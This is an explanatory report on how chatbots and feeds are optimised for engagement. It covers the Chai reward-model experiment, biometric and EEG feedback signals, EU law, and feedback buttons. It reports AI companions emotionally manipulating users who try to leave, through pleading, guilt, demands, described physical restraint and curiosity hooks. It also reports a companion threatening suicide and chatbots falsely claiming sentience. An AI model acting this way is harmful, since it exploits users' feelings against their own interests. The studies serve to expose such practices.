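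Attorneys general from across the country accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children. A settlement proposed in August would let users under 18 choose a feed without personalised recommendations if a court approves it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* describes the personalised feed as working from "a prediction of what will keep the user on the platform".

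Teenagers will also be able to turn off autoplay, and Meta (2026) says they will then have to tap or swipe before more content plays. Viewing time would begin with a deliberate action, although someone who swipes may not know what the next video will show.

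## What keeps people talking to a chatbot?

A chatbot conversation stops unless the user types something, so sending a message is more deliberate than letting a video autoplay. Developers can measure how many messages a conversation lasts, how often users answer a reply, and whether they come back on a later day, and can use any of these measures as a reward. But people also type to correct a mistake, to defend themselves or to comfort someone.

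For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. Another woman's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and she used up her free messages winning him back, then had to pay for more. A third had decided to delete her companion app, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Guilt, irritation and worry can therefore raise all three counts, though such a small study cannot show how often this happens.

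### The Chai experiment

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company trained reward models on users' behaviour. The researchers assumed that users who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often.

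One of their labels marked a chatbot's reply as engaging if the user sent at least $K$ more messages after it. With $K = 2$, the last two replies in every conversation get the label 0 and all earlier replies get the label 1. Even a perfect answer to "good night" gets a 0 if the user then goes to sleep, while an answer that irritates the user into sending two more messages gets a 1.

The chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters that the company had fine-tuned on novels and other literature. For each user message it wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. This is fairly gentle optimisation, since the chatbot itself did not change. Even so, a reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies made conversations about 51 percent longer than having no reward model. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 70 percent.)

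Irvine and colleagues also compared reward models trained on three labels over thirty days, giving each model its own group of new users. One label used the app's "retry" button, which people press to get a different reply. Retention is the share of users active on day 30, and all changes are relative to a group with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
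|---|---|---|
| The conversation will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Pressing retry is a rough sign of dissatisfaction, so the retry label has some information about whether users liked a response that the first label lacks. The retry label barely lengthened conversations but improved retention about twice as much as the first label did. The combined label had the highest retention, although its lead over the retry label is within the margin of error. Chai could have missed the retry label's effect on retention, because it normally tested retention only for reward models that had set a new record for conversation length.

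*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that the people who had the longest sessions with Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, had fewer sessions, though this is only a correlation.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users enjoyed the longer conversations or had wanted to stop sooner. The app asked for star ratings on about 5 percent of replies, and the researchers tried using these as training labels but did not report whether ratings rose. Users pressed retry about 8 percent less often with each of the three reward models. This is some evidence that they found the replies more satisfactory, but not that they were glad to have stayed longer.

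The averages also left out conversations of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones made the average unstable. So the experiment can't show what happened in the longest conversations, where compulsive use would be most worrying.

*What you reward is what you learn* (2026), a field study of a talking robot, compared rewards more directly. The robot learned how fast to speak and how much detail to give. It settled on a normal speed when the reward was users' ratings, but favoured either slow, concise speech or fast, detailed speech when the reward was a conversation of at least two turns. Although the public setting and the available speaking styles were the same for both rewards, rewarding more turns did not teach the robot the style that people rated best.

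### Saying goodbye to a companion

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving, as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12 to 23 percent of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some groups of long conversations. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that a goodbye gives an app that earns money from engagement a reason to act, because the user has just said they are leaving.

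The researchers tested 200 farewells on each of six popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the answer. Two of them judged the answer emotionally manipulative in 59 percent of tests on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai, 13.5 percent on Chai, and none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37 percent is the average without Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31 percent.

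About a third of the manipulative answers suggested the user was leaving too soon. Others begged the user not to go, demanded an explanation, or hinted at something the user would miss. Some described physically holding the user back.

To test whether such answers keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. Each participant then had to choose a goodbye to send, and received one of six answers at random. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The table shows the averages after Jessie's answer.

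| Jessie's answer | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A plea not to leave | 0.93 | 42 |
| A complaint about leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A promise of "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

All five manipulative answers increased messages, words and time. This is strong evidence that the answers caused people to stay, because the researchers assigned the answers at random. But the participants were leaving a paid task, not a companion they had chosen, and some may have thought they were expected to respond.

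### Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment

Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty and keen to continue for enjoyment they had felt when Jessie's answer arrived. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular feeling. If an answer raises curiosity by $a$ points, and each point of curiosity goes with $b$ more messages, then curiosity accounts for

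$$a \times b$$

of the extra messages.

Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five manipulative answers, but not the extra time. People seem to have sent short retorts or corrections and then left. Curiosity explained some of the extra messages, words and time after the promise of "one more thing". After the plea not to leave, the indirect effect through curiosity was negative, perhaps because a chatbot that seemed needy made people less interested in what came next. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained a significant part of the increase after any of the answers.

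In a second experiment, 1,160 people chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes, after which the chatbot either said a neutral goodbye or promised "one more thing". The promise raised curiosity from about 50 to 68 points out of 100 after the short chat, and from 52 to 68 after the long one. Enjoyment was about 57 in all the groups. The promise kept people talking as effectively after 5 minutes as after 15.

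These results show that people can send more messages without enjoying the conversation more, but they don't show that people had an unpleasant time. Participants were moderately positive about continuing whether or not Jessie had promised to tell them something. People can also welcome curiosity even when it leads them to something they don't enjoy, as in Oosterwijk's experiments on morbid curiosity. Anger is a clearer case of a negative feeling that led people to send more messages.

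Curiosity also explains less of the effect than the paper's summary suggests. In the second experiment, the promise raised rated curiosity by about 15 points after the longer chat, and each point was associated with roughly 0.016 more messages, or 0.25 messages in total. After the shorter chat, the total was 0.30 messages. The same promise had added about 3.4 messages in the first experiment. If it added a similar number in the second, rated curiosity accounted for less than a tenth of them.

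Politeness may account for much of the rest. When someone is told there is "one more thing", it is rude to leave without asking what it is. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations from the first experiment and judged that 43 percent of participants had responded politely, 31 percent out of curiosity, and 15 percent negatively. Three-quarters had repeated that they were leaving. But participants did not rate politeness, so the mediation analysis could not test it.

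Participants also rated their feelings after they had finished talking, so some of the anger that the analysis treats as the cause of the extra conversation may have been a result of it.

One participant answered the promise with "Sure what is it?" and another answered the arm-grabbing with "Are you threatening me?" The replies are plainly different, but a reward based on the number of messages counts each as one, just as Facebook's formula once counted "love" and "angry" reactions equally.

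### Effects on the company

An app that annoys people into staying might lose them later. To study this, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app from a fictional company and showed them a goodbye followed by one of the six kinds of answer. They then rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

Participants' average wish to leave was 46 after a neutral answer, 60 after the demand for an answer, 70 after the plea not to leave and 74 after the arm-grabbing. After the plea and the arm-grabbing, they were also much more inclined to criticise the company publicly and more inclined to think it deserved to be sued. The promise of "one more thing" had produced by far the most messages, but it had no significant effect on the wish to leave or on any of the measures of opinion.

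A company that tracked complaints and cancellations might therefore drop the crudest tactics and keep the most effective one. De Freitas says in an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing that this tactic is manipulative. But participants in the experiment did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they may have noticed and not minded much. They were also judging a single exchange on a fictional app, and repeated use might change their minds.

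### Coming back without liking it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that wanting an AI companion and liking it can diverge over a month. Return visits may therefore not show that people like a chatbot, though they seem a better sign of satisfaction than long conversations because people have had time to reconsider.

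Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama 3.1 that were more or less "relationship-seeking". They adjusted the model's internal activations to make it warmer and more inclined to simulate emotion, or colder and more formal. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

On a 100-point scale, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones after the first conversation. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

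Participants still liked the relationship-seeking versions better on average, so they were not returning to something they hated. The study also required them to talk every weekday, so their visits were not free choices. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. The experiment therefore supports a narrower point, that people can increasingly want to return to a chatbot even as they enjoy it less.

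*Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study that followed people who kept using chatbots, found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Among 331 continuing users, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Unhappy people may also be more likely to keep a companion, so the chatbot may not have caused the decline.

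### What is known about training

The Chai paper is direct evidence that a company trained reward models on continued conversation. Most of the other evidence about companion apps concerns how chatbots behave, which is weaker evidence of how they were trained. Chen and Hiniker describe companions as "designed to hold onto users", but they inferred this from interviews and chat excerpts. In their most alarming example, a companion threatened suicide when a user wanted to break up. Another user had based that companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role.

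De Freitas and colleagues likewise leave open whether manipulative farewells come from optimisation, developers' instructions or some side effect of fine-tuning. In their audit, Chai, the company known to have trained on conversation length, had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that had any, which is evidence against a simple explanation. But Chai may have changed its models or training between 2023 and the audit, so the result doesn't rule out training on conversation length as a cause.

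*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the rest of a conversation was, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50 percent longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. A reward model trained to predict length from such logs could learn to favour romance and false claims of sentience, even if neither had caused people to stay. These correlations are not evidence that any company trained a model this way.

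Companies disagree about whether to optimise chatbots for engagement. Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot exists to entertain, so engagement is the right thing to optimise. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejects time spent as its measure of success. It says it cares more about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. In the same statement, OpenAI introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

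OpenAI also says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It does not say in this statement that it uses return visits as a training reward. But if a company tests two versions of a chatbot and keeps whichever brings more people back, it is selecting for return visits even if no reward model predicts them. Outsiders can do little to check how often this happens. The Congressional Research Service noted in August 2026 that much of what is known about people's interactions with chatbots comes from short studies or from the companies themselves.

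## Which bodily and brain measures carry the sign?

Someone who sends a chatbot an angry reply may be frowning, and electrodes above the eyebrow can record the frown. Several other bodily and brain responses differ between good and bad events. All of these measures are imperfect, because some also respond to arousal or surprise, and others show only that an event was worse than expected, not that it was unpleasant.

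### Frowning and smiling

Facial electromyography measures the electrical activity of facial muscles and can detect contractions too slight to see. Researchers mostly measure the corrugator, which draws the eyebrows together in a frown, and the zygomaticus, which raises the corners of the mouth in a smile.

*Disappointment and regret enhance corrugator reactivity in a gambling task* found that the corrugator responded more strongly to more unpleasant pictures and that the zygomaticus responded more strongly, though less reliably, to more pleasant ones. When the same people gambled, the corrugator responded most to large losses. This response was not just a copy of an expression in a photograph, because the participants themselves were losing money.

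The smile is harder to interpret than the frown. *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device* found that activity in the corrugator, a frowning muscle, fell steadily as valence rose. Activity in the smiling muscles was lowest near neutral and rose toward both ends. It was higher on the pleasant side, but moderate activity could come from either side. A smile may also reflect the mood of the material. *A Minimal Setup for Spontaneous Smile Quantification Applicable for Valence Detection* (Nascimben and Ramsøy, 2020) recorded the zygomaticus, a smiling muscle, during music videos and found that smiling was more closely related to people's ratings of a video's emotional tone than to how much they liked it.

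The link with feeling is also weak. In *Relationships among Facial Mimicry, Emotional Experience, and Emotion Recognition*, people watched moving facial expressions and rated how they felt. Felt valence correlated at −0.26 with corrugator activity and 0.28 with zygomaticus activity, so each muscle accounted for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation. Both muscles showed little relation to arousal, as a signed measure should. However, some of the activity may have been imitation of the faces.

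Measuring frowns can also miss some kinds of aversion. In *Multilevel analysis of facial expressions of emotion and script*, the corrugator (frown) muscle was more active for anger, fear and surprise than for neutral material, disgust or sadness. A system that relied on frowns might overlook disgust, which can also shorten the time people spend looking, and might mistake surprise for displeasure.

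Studies of written words, which matter most for chatbots, give mixed results. In *Bodily Reactions to Emotional Words Referring to Own versus Other People's Emotions*, which measured responses over four seconds, the corrugator relaxed during positive words. *Perceiving emotions in visual stimuli* measured only the first second and found no significant effect of valence on either muscle. Its data were too weak to rule out an effect, and the muscles may need longer to respond to a word than to a picture.

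### The startle blink and frontal alpha asymmetry

A sudden loud noise makes people blink, and electrodes under the eye can measure how strongly. The blink is stronger while a person looks at an unpleasant picture and weaker while they look at a pleasant one. Peter Lang and his colleagues, who developed the method in the late 1980s, explain this by treating the blink as a defensive reflex. In their account, an unpleasant picture activates the defensive system, which strengthens the blink, while a pleasant picture activates the appetitive system, which weakens it.

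The startle blink is one of the few bodily responses that pleasant and unpleasant pictures move in opposite directions from neutral, but it is a poor source of everyday feedback. The software has to interrupt people with unpleasant bursts of noise, and the blinks weaken with repetition. If the noise comes within a few hundred milliseconds of the picture, an absorbing picture of either kind can weaken the blink because it holds the person's attention. The difference between pleasant and unpleasant pictures is also clearest when the pictures are arousing, so the method is of little use for measuring mild likes and dislikes.

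Frontal alpha asymmetry requires no noise. Alpha waves are brain rhythms of about 8 to 13 cycles per second, and they are usually stronger where the cortex is less active. Researchers compare the two sides of the forehead with

$$\ln(\text{alpha on the right}) - \ln(\text{alpha on the left}),$$

which is positive when the left side is relatively more active. The psychologist Richard Davidson proposed that the left side is more involved in approach and positive emotion, and the right side in withdrawal and negative emotion.

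Anger makes it hard to interpret this measure as valence. It is usually unpleasant, but it makes people want to confront something, and experiments have linked it to greater activity on the left. The measure may therefore track approach and withdrawal, so someone writing a furious reply to a chatbot could appear enthusiastic. Researchers also dispute how reliable the measure is, since the results depend partly on the choice of reference electrode and studies often disagree. People differ in their asymmetry at rest, as Suo and colleagues' participants did, so a single reading mixes a person's usual pattern with their reaction.

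### Better or worse than expected

About a quarter to a third of a second after people learn the result of a choice, the voltage over the front and middle of the head is more positive for good news than for bad. Researchers call this difference the reward positivity. They commonly interpret it as a reward prediction error, the gap between the reward $r$ that a person receives and the value $V$ that they expected:

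$$\delta = r - V.$$

Someone who expected to win ten dollars and wins six has a prediction error of −4, while someone who expected to lose ten and loses four has an error of +6. The sign shows whether the outcome was better or worse than expected, so a pleasant outcome can produce a negative signal and an unpleasant one a positive signal. A chatbot trained on this signal might be rewarded for a poor answer if the user had expected a worse one.

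Grey (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, measured the reward positivity and the P300 in a game where players made several choices before learning whether they had won. The size of each wave depended on whether the feedback was good and whether the player expected it, and the effect of one depended on the other. A program that used the size of either wave would therefore need an estimate of what the person had expected.

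Fouragnan, Queirazza and colleagues (2017), in *Spatiotemporal neural characterization of prediction error valence and surprise during reward learning*, separate a prediction error into its sign, which is whether the outcome was better or worse than expected, and surprise, which is the size of the gap in either direction. Westwood (2025), in *Neural characteristics of reward and punishment learning for optimising decision-making*, looked for each in EEG and pupil size. About thirty people repeatedly chose between two symbols, one with a 70 percent chance of a good outcome and the other with a 30 percent chance. These chances swapped roughly every 20 choices. In some blocks people could win or not win, and in others they could lose or avoid losing.

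Classifiers trained on each person's EEG could separate good outcomes from bad ones, beginning about 170 milliseconds after the feedback. They could do this even in blocks where the best possible outcome was avoiding a loss, so the signal again distinguished better from worse rather than pleasant from unpleasant. Their output mostly did not reflect how surprising the outcome was. Pupil size mostly tracked surprise instead, with pupils widening more after surprising outcomes in both kinds of block.

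Both halves of the division have exceptions. For bad outcomes, a later part of the EEG response varied with the size of the prediction error. Pupils widened more for bad outcomes than for good ones, and more in the blocks with losses.

Other experiments disagree about how strongly the pupil's response depends on whether an outcome is good or bad. *Individual differences in eye blink rate* found similar widening for unexpected gains and unexpected losses, and *How pupil responses track value-based decision-making during and after reinforcement learning* found that the response to feedback did not depend on whether the feedback was good. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of affected beliefs*, by contrast, pupils widened with surprise and also widened more when feedback about the participants themselves was worse than expected. *Pupil dilation offers a time-window on prediction error* found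 a signed pupil response, but only about two to three seconds after the event. Pupil size seems to reflect mainly surprise and arousal, with a larger response to bad news in some tasks.

### Combining two imperfect measures

Two measures that each mix strength and sign can sometimes reveal the sign together. Suppose they respond to valence $v$ as

$$A_1 = a_1|v| + b_1v, \qquad A_2 = a_2|v| + b_2v.$$

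In each equation, the first term is the unsigned part and the second is the signed part. Multiplying $A_2$ by $a_1$ and $A_1$ by $a_2$, then subtracting, cancels the unsigned parts and leaves

$$v = \frac{a_1A_2 - a_2A_1}{a_1b_2 - a_2b_1}.$$

This works whenever $a_1b_2$ differs from $a_2b_1$. If the two are equal, the measures rise and fall in the same proportions, and the second repeats whatever ambiguity the first has. (A measure whose signed part outweighs its unsigned part needs no partner.)

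For example, let $A_1 = 2|v|$, which is perfectly unsigned, and $A_2 = |v| - 0.5v$, which rises for both valences but more steeply for unpleasant things. If $A_1 = 4$, $v$ is either −2 or +2. Then $A_2$ would be 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the two measures together determine $v$, though neither could alone.

Noise makes this harder, especially when the two measures are nearly alike. If each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the calculated valence has a standard deviation of

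$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2}}{|a_1b_2 - a_2b_1|}.$$

In the example this is about $2.2\sigma$. If the lean in $A_2$ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, it becomes about $22\sigma$. The second reading would be 2.1 for the unpleasant item and 1.9 for the pleasant one, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. If $\sigma$ is 1 and the two items are equally likely, a program choosing between −2 and +2 would get the sign right about 84 percent of the time with a lean of 0.5, and 54 percent with a lean of 0.05.

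The two facial muscles give an example of how much combining two real measures might help. In the experiment with moving expressions, their activity was almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so each added information that the other lacked. If the data followed bell curves, predictions of whether a person's felt valence was above or below the median would be right 58 or 59 percent of the time using either muscle alone, and about 62 percent using both.

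The calculation also assumes that only valence affects the readings. Suppose $A_1$ is pupil size, and a surprising but neutral event raises it to 4 while $A_2$ stays at 0. The formula gives $v = +4$, which indicates strong liking even though the event was neutral. A program could detect the inconsistency, because a valence of +4 should have produced a pupil reading of 8, but it still could not determine how the person felt.

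Adding a measure can make some decisions worse even when it helps on average. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) calculates, for each decision, how much the prediction error falls when a robot's perception system also uses EEG. The result can be negative, meaning that EEG increased the error. The paper also tests whether any improvement depends on EEG from that moment, since a system might improve for reasons unrelated to the person's brain activity.

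### Training machines on signed signals

Developers have used signed signals mainly with robots and games, where it is fairly clear what counts as a mistake. In an early example, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016, *Face valuing*) trained a program to choose the right grip for an object while a webcam recorded the user's eyebrows and mouth. The user pressed a button when the program did something wrong, and each press counted as −5. The program learned which expressions tended to come before a press and used them to avoid mistakes. With a new object in every round, it needed about 137 presses over 15 rounds, compared with 624 for a program that had no facial data.

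The button supplied the sign, and the user's facial expressions extended its effect. But the experiment had only one user, who was well trained and whom the researchers had asked to make simple, repeatable expressions as expressively as possible. Such expressions are close to explicit feedback, and ordinary users' faces would probably be harder to read.

Error-related potentials require no acting. These are brain responses that occur when a person notices a mistake, whether their own or a machine's. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used them to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a red can and put it down elsewhere without hitting a lemon, a cereal box and other obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability $p$ that an EEG recording showed an error response, and the arm received the reward

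$$1 - p,$$

along with rewards for finishing and penalties for collisions. A move with an 80 percent chance of having looked wrong earned 0.2 from the EEG part.

Kim compared this with a sparse reward, which covered only success and collisions, and a dense reward, which also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path. The table shows the success rate at each stage of training.

| Reward | Early | Middle | Late |
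|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Sparse plus EEG | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| Dense | 6% | 25% | 54% |

The EEG reward clearly beat the sparse reward, although the decoder was usually only 70 to 90 percent accurate. The final gap between the EEG and dense rewards was 15 percentage points, and results varied widely between training runs, though Kim calls the two rewards comparable.

The EEG that Kim replayed during the simulation came from an older experiment in which 12 people watched a real robot, so nobody was watching this arm. To guide the arm with these recordings, the software presumably had to decide which moves were errors and then supply a matching brain response. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a robot can learn from a decoder that is often wrong, but it is no evidence that the arm learned what any of the 12 people wanted.

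An error signal also indicates only that an action was wrong, not that anything was unpleasant. If a robot brings tea to someone who asked for coffee, the person may notice the mistake and still enjoy the tea. If it correctly delivers a letter with bad news, the person may be upset but has no mistake to notice. This hardly matters for robot control, where the aim is to get the action right. But a feed or companion chatbot that treated the absence of an error response as liking could make serious mistakes, because a distressing crash video that plays as expected contains no error.

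*Neural Value Alignment*, published in a journal in August 2026 by researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, and Microsoft Research Asia, describes a system designed to identify what kind of mistake a person has noticed. According to KAIST's announcement, EEG recordings of people watching an AI perform tasks showed different brain responses when the AI had misunderstood the goal than when it pursued the right goal by an unexpected method. If a person wants a drink, handing them an empty cup to wash is the first kind of mistake, and fetching a bottle when they expected a glass is the second.

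The researchers trained a deep learning model to recognise these responses, so that an AI could look for a new goal in the first case and only change its method in the second. In simulations, an AI that used both responses adapted faster to a sudden change of goal than one that used either response alone or only the person's behaviour. These responses are more useful than a bare error signal, but they still concern what the person intended. The simulations do not show how well the system would work with people wearing the equipment and correcting a real machine.

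*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that brain activity reflecting how much a person values something is more promising. One example is activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that tracks the value of a chosen action. Such signals might track liking more closely, but the paper reports that little research uses them to train AI.

### New people and new settings

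Accuracy in decoding valence from a new person in a new setting depends heavily on the sensor, the material and what the researchers count as positive, so no single figure describes it. Figures much higher than the 62 percent calculated for the two facial muscles usually come from easier tests. The 62 percent is a rough guide to what weak signals can do, and it comes from one experiment with one kind of material.

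In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) show how much results depend on the test. They recorded 25 people watching or controlling a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. They used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a headband shines infrared light through the forehead to detect changes in blood flow in the brain. They then trained classifiers to predict from the recordings whether the play was good or poor. The table shows the classifiers' F1 scores, where guessing would score about 0.50.

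| Training data | Test data | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| One person | The same person | 0.79 |
| A group | The same group | 0.67 on average |
| A group | A new person | 0.44 to 0.54 |
| A group and a fifth of a new person's data | The rest of that person's data | 0.52 to 0.57 |

The classifiers did well on people whose data they had been trained on, but on average did no better than chance on anyone else. Some calibration helped a little. The classifiers were tested on how well a game was going, not how pleasant it was to watch, and participants described some of both the good and the bad play as boring. The researchers have not yet trained a game-playing program on the signal.

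Tests within one person look better because a classifier can learn that person's own pattern, including the fit of the headband and their state that day. Overlapping data can also raise the scores. Santaniello and colleagues cut the recordings into windows of 5 to 7 seconds, each starting 1 or 2 seconds after the last. If neighbouring windows are split between the training and test sets, most of the data in a test window may also be in the training set.

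Some signals carry over between people better than others. Kim tested the error decoder on each of the 12 people in turn, after training it on the other 11, and accuracy was mostly between 70 and 90 percent. But everyone had watched the same robot in the same experiment, so the decoder was not tested in a new setting. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a paper on the same system, notes that many earlier systems needed calibration for each user.

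Posed faces also make the task easier, because people look at different parts of a happy face and an angry one. Bilalpur, Kia and colleagues (2020), in *Gender and Emotion Recognition from Implicit User Behavior Signals*, recorded EEG and eye movements from 28 people as they identified the emotions on photographs of actors. Classifiers using these signals could tell positive from negative faces with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the labels described the face in the photograph, not the viewer's feelings, so a classifier can identify the expression from the viewer's gaze even if the faces don't affect how the viewer feels.

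Facial responses also differ between people for reasons unrelated to feeling. *Facial feedback and autonomic responsiveness reflect impaired emotional processing in Parkinson's Disease* found that both the frowning and smiling muscles responded less in people with the disease. A system calibrated on healthy people's faces might mistake these weaker responses for indifference.

### Privacy and European law

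A sensor that can show whether someone is pleased can reveal other things about them. Bilalpur and colleagues also identified viewers' gender from the same EEG and eye movements, again with a score above 0.9. They describe such signals as compatible with privacy, because nobody can record them without a person's cooperation, but also suggest using their design for "large-scale user profiling". Someone who agrees to wear a headset so that a chatbot can learn what they like has not necessarily agreed to be profiled. Calibration adds a further burden, because each user has to supply labelled recordings.

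The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban began on 2 February 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act's list of banned practices to cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the ban on inferring emotions. The European Commission said it would begin enforcing the bans on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy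 Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

A later post in that series, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, explains that the ban applies to inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines broadly enough to include physiological and behavioural characteristics. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to hiring and school admissions. The Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction, amusement, surprise and disgust, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue. Lawmakers justified the ban partly by the limited reliability of such systems and how poorly they generalise, which the fNIRS results also show for a related task.

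An employer therefore could not use frown sensors to train an office assistant on how satisfied its staff were. It is less clear whether the ban covers error-related potentials. It does not mention inferring intentions, so a system that uses these potentials only to detect that a robot has done something unintended may be allowed, though the Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering intentions too. A system that logs how long workers look at a screen without inferring emotion also seems to fall outside the ban. The law may therefore let an employer collect signals that do not separate liking from aversion, but not infer from them which of the two a worker feels.

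Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition from biometric data as high-risk but does not ban it under this provision. A company could sell a headset that adapts a game to the player's mood at home, subject to requirements for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed these requirements for certain systems until December 2027. The Commission's guidelines also exclude emotions inferred from written text, so the ban does not stop an office chatbot from inferring from a typed complaint that the user is annoyed.

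## How can behaviour and direct answers supply the sign?

A platform can learn whether people like what they watch without using sensors, by adding a button for hiding posts, asking survey questions, looking for complaints in what people type, or checking who comes back. These sources produce much less data than dwell time does, so researchers usually combine the two, using the small amount of signed data to interpret the larger amount of unsigned data.

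### What a hide button reveals

Suppose people watch 1,000 videos for a long time and dislike 300 of them. They hide 30 of the videos they dislike (10 percent) and, perhaps by accident, 7 of the 700 they like (1 percent). If someone hides a video, the chance that they disliked it is 30 out of 37, or 81 percent.

That leaves 963 videos that nobody hid, and people disliked 270 of those, or 28 percent. Without a hide button, the platform could have guessed 30 percent. So a hide is strong evidence of dislike, but the absence of one is almost no evidence of whether someone liked the video. A platform that treated every video nobody hid as liked would be wrong about 270 of them.

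Collecting more hides doesn't solve this, because the proportions would be the same for a million videos. The platform also can't tell from the hides alone that people hide 10 percent of what they dislike. The same 37 hides could come from 100 disliked videos, of which people hid 28, and 900 liked ones, of which they hid 9.

To tell these cases apart, the platform has to ask people. If it asks viewers about a random sample of 200 of the videos and everyone answers, its estimate of the share disliked will have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is easily small enough to distinguish 30 percent from 10 percent. The sample has to be random because people who volunteer feedback may not resemble everyone else. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms that already do something like this. They ask some users whether a post was worth their time,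 then train a model to predict the answers for other posts.

### One trusted signal as an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, use one signal with a clear meaning, which they call the anchor, to interpret all the others. They tried the method on Twitter notifications that recommended tweets, using three days of data from millions of users. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

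A simplified version shows how this works. If only people who dislike a notification press the button, and they are equally likely to press it whatever else they do, then

$$P(\text{disliked} \mid \text{lingered}) = \frac{P(\text{pressed} \mid \text{lingered})}{P(\text{pressed} \mid \text{disliked})}.$$

Suppose people press the button on 3 percent of the notifications they linger over, and on 10 percent of those they dislike. Then they must have disliked 30 percent of the notifications they lingered over. The platform can calculate this without asking anyone about lingering.

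People are more likely to press the button after opening a notification, probably because they need to see what it is. Suppose people who dislike a notification press the button 10 percent of the time if they have opened it, but only 4 percent of the time overall. Everyone who lingers has opened the notification, so 10 percent is the right figure to divide by. Dividing by 4 percent would wrongly suggest that people disliked 75 percent of what they lingered over.

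Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with the real data. The table shows their estimates of the probability that a user valued a notification, given what the user did. They set the probability at 50 percent before taking any behaviour into account.

| What the user did | Ignoring the effect of opening | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 44% | 69% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
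| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Retweeted | 72% | 96% |
| Lingered for more than 20 seconds | 30% | 99% |

A long look went from being evidence of dislike to being stronger evidence of liking than a retweet. Both columns used the same data and anchor; the researchers changed only their assumption about what leads people to press the button.

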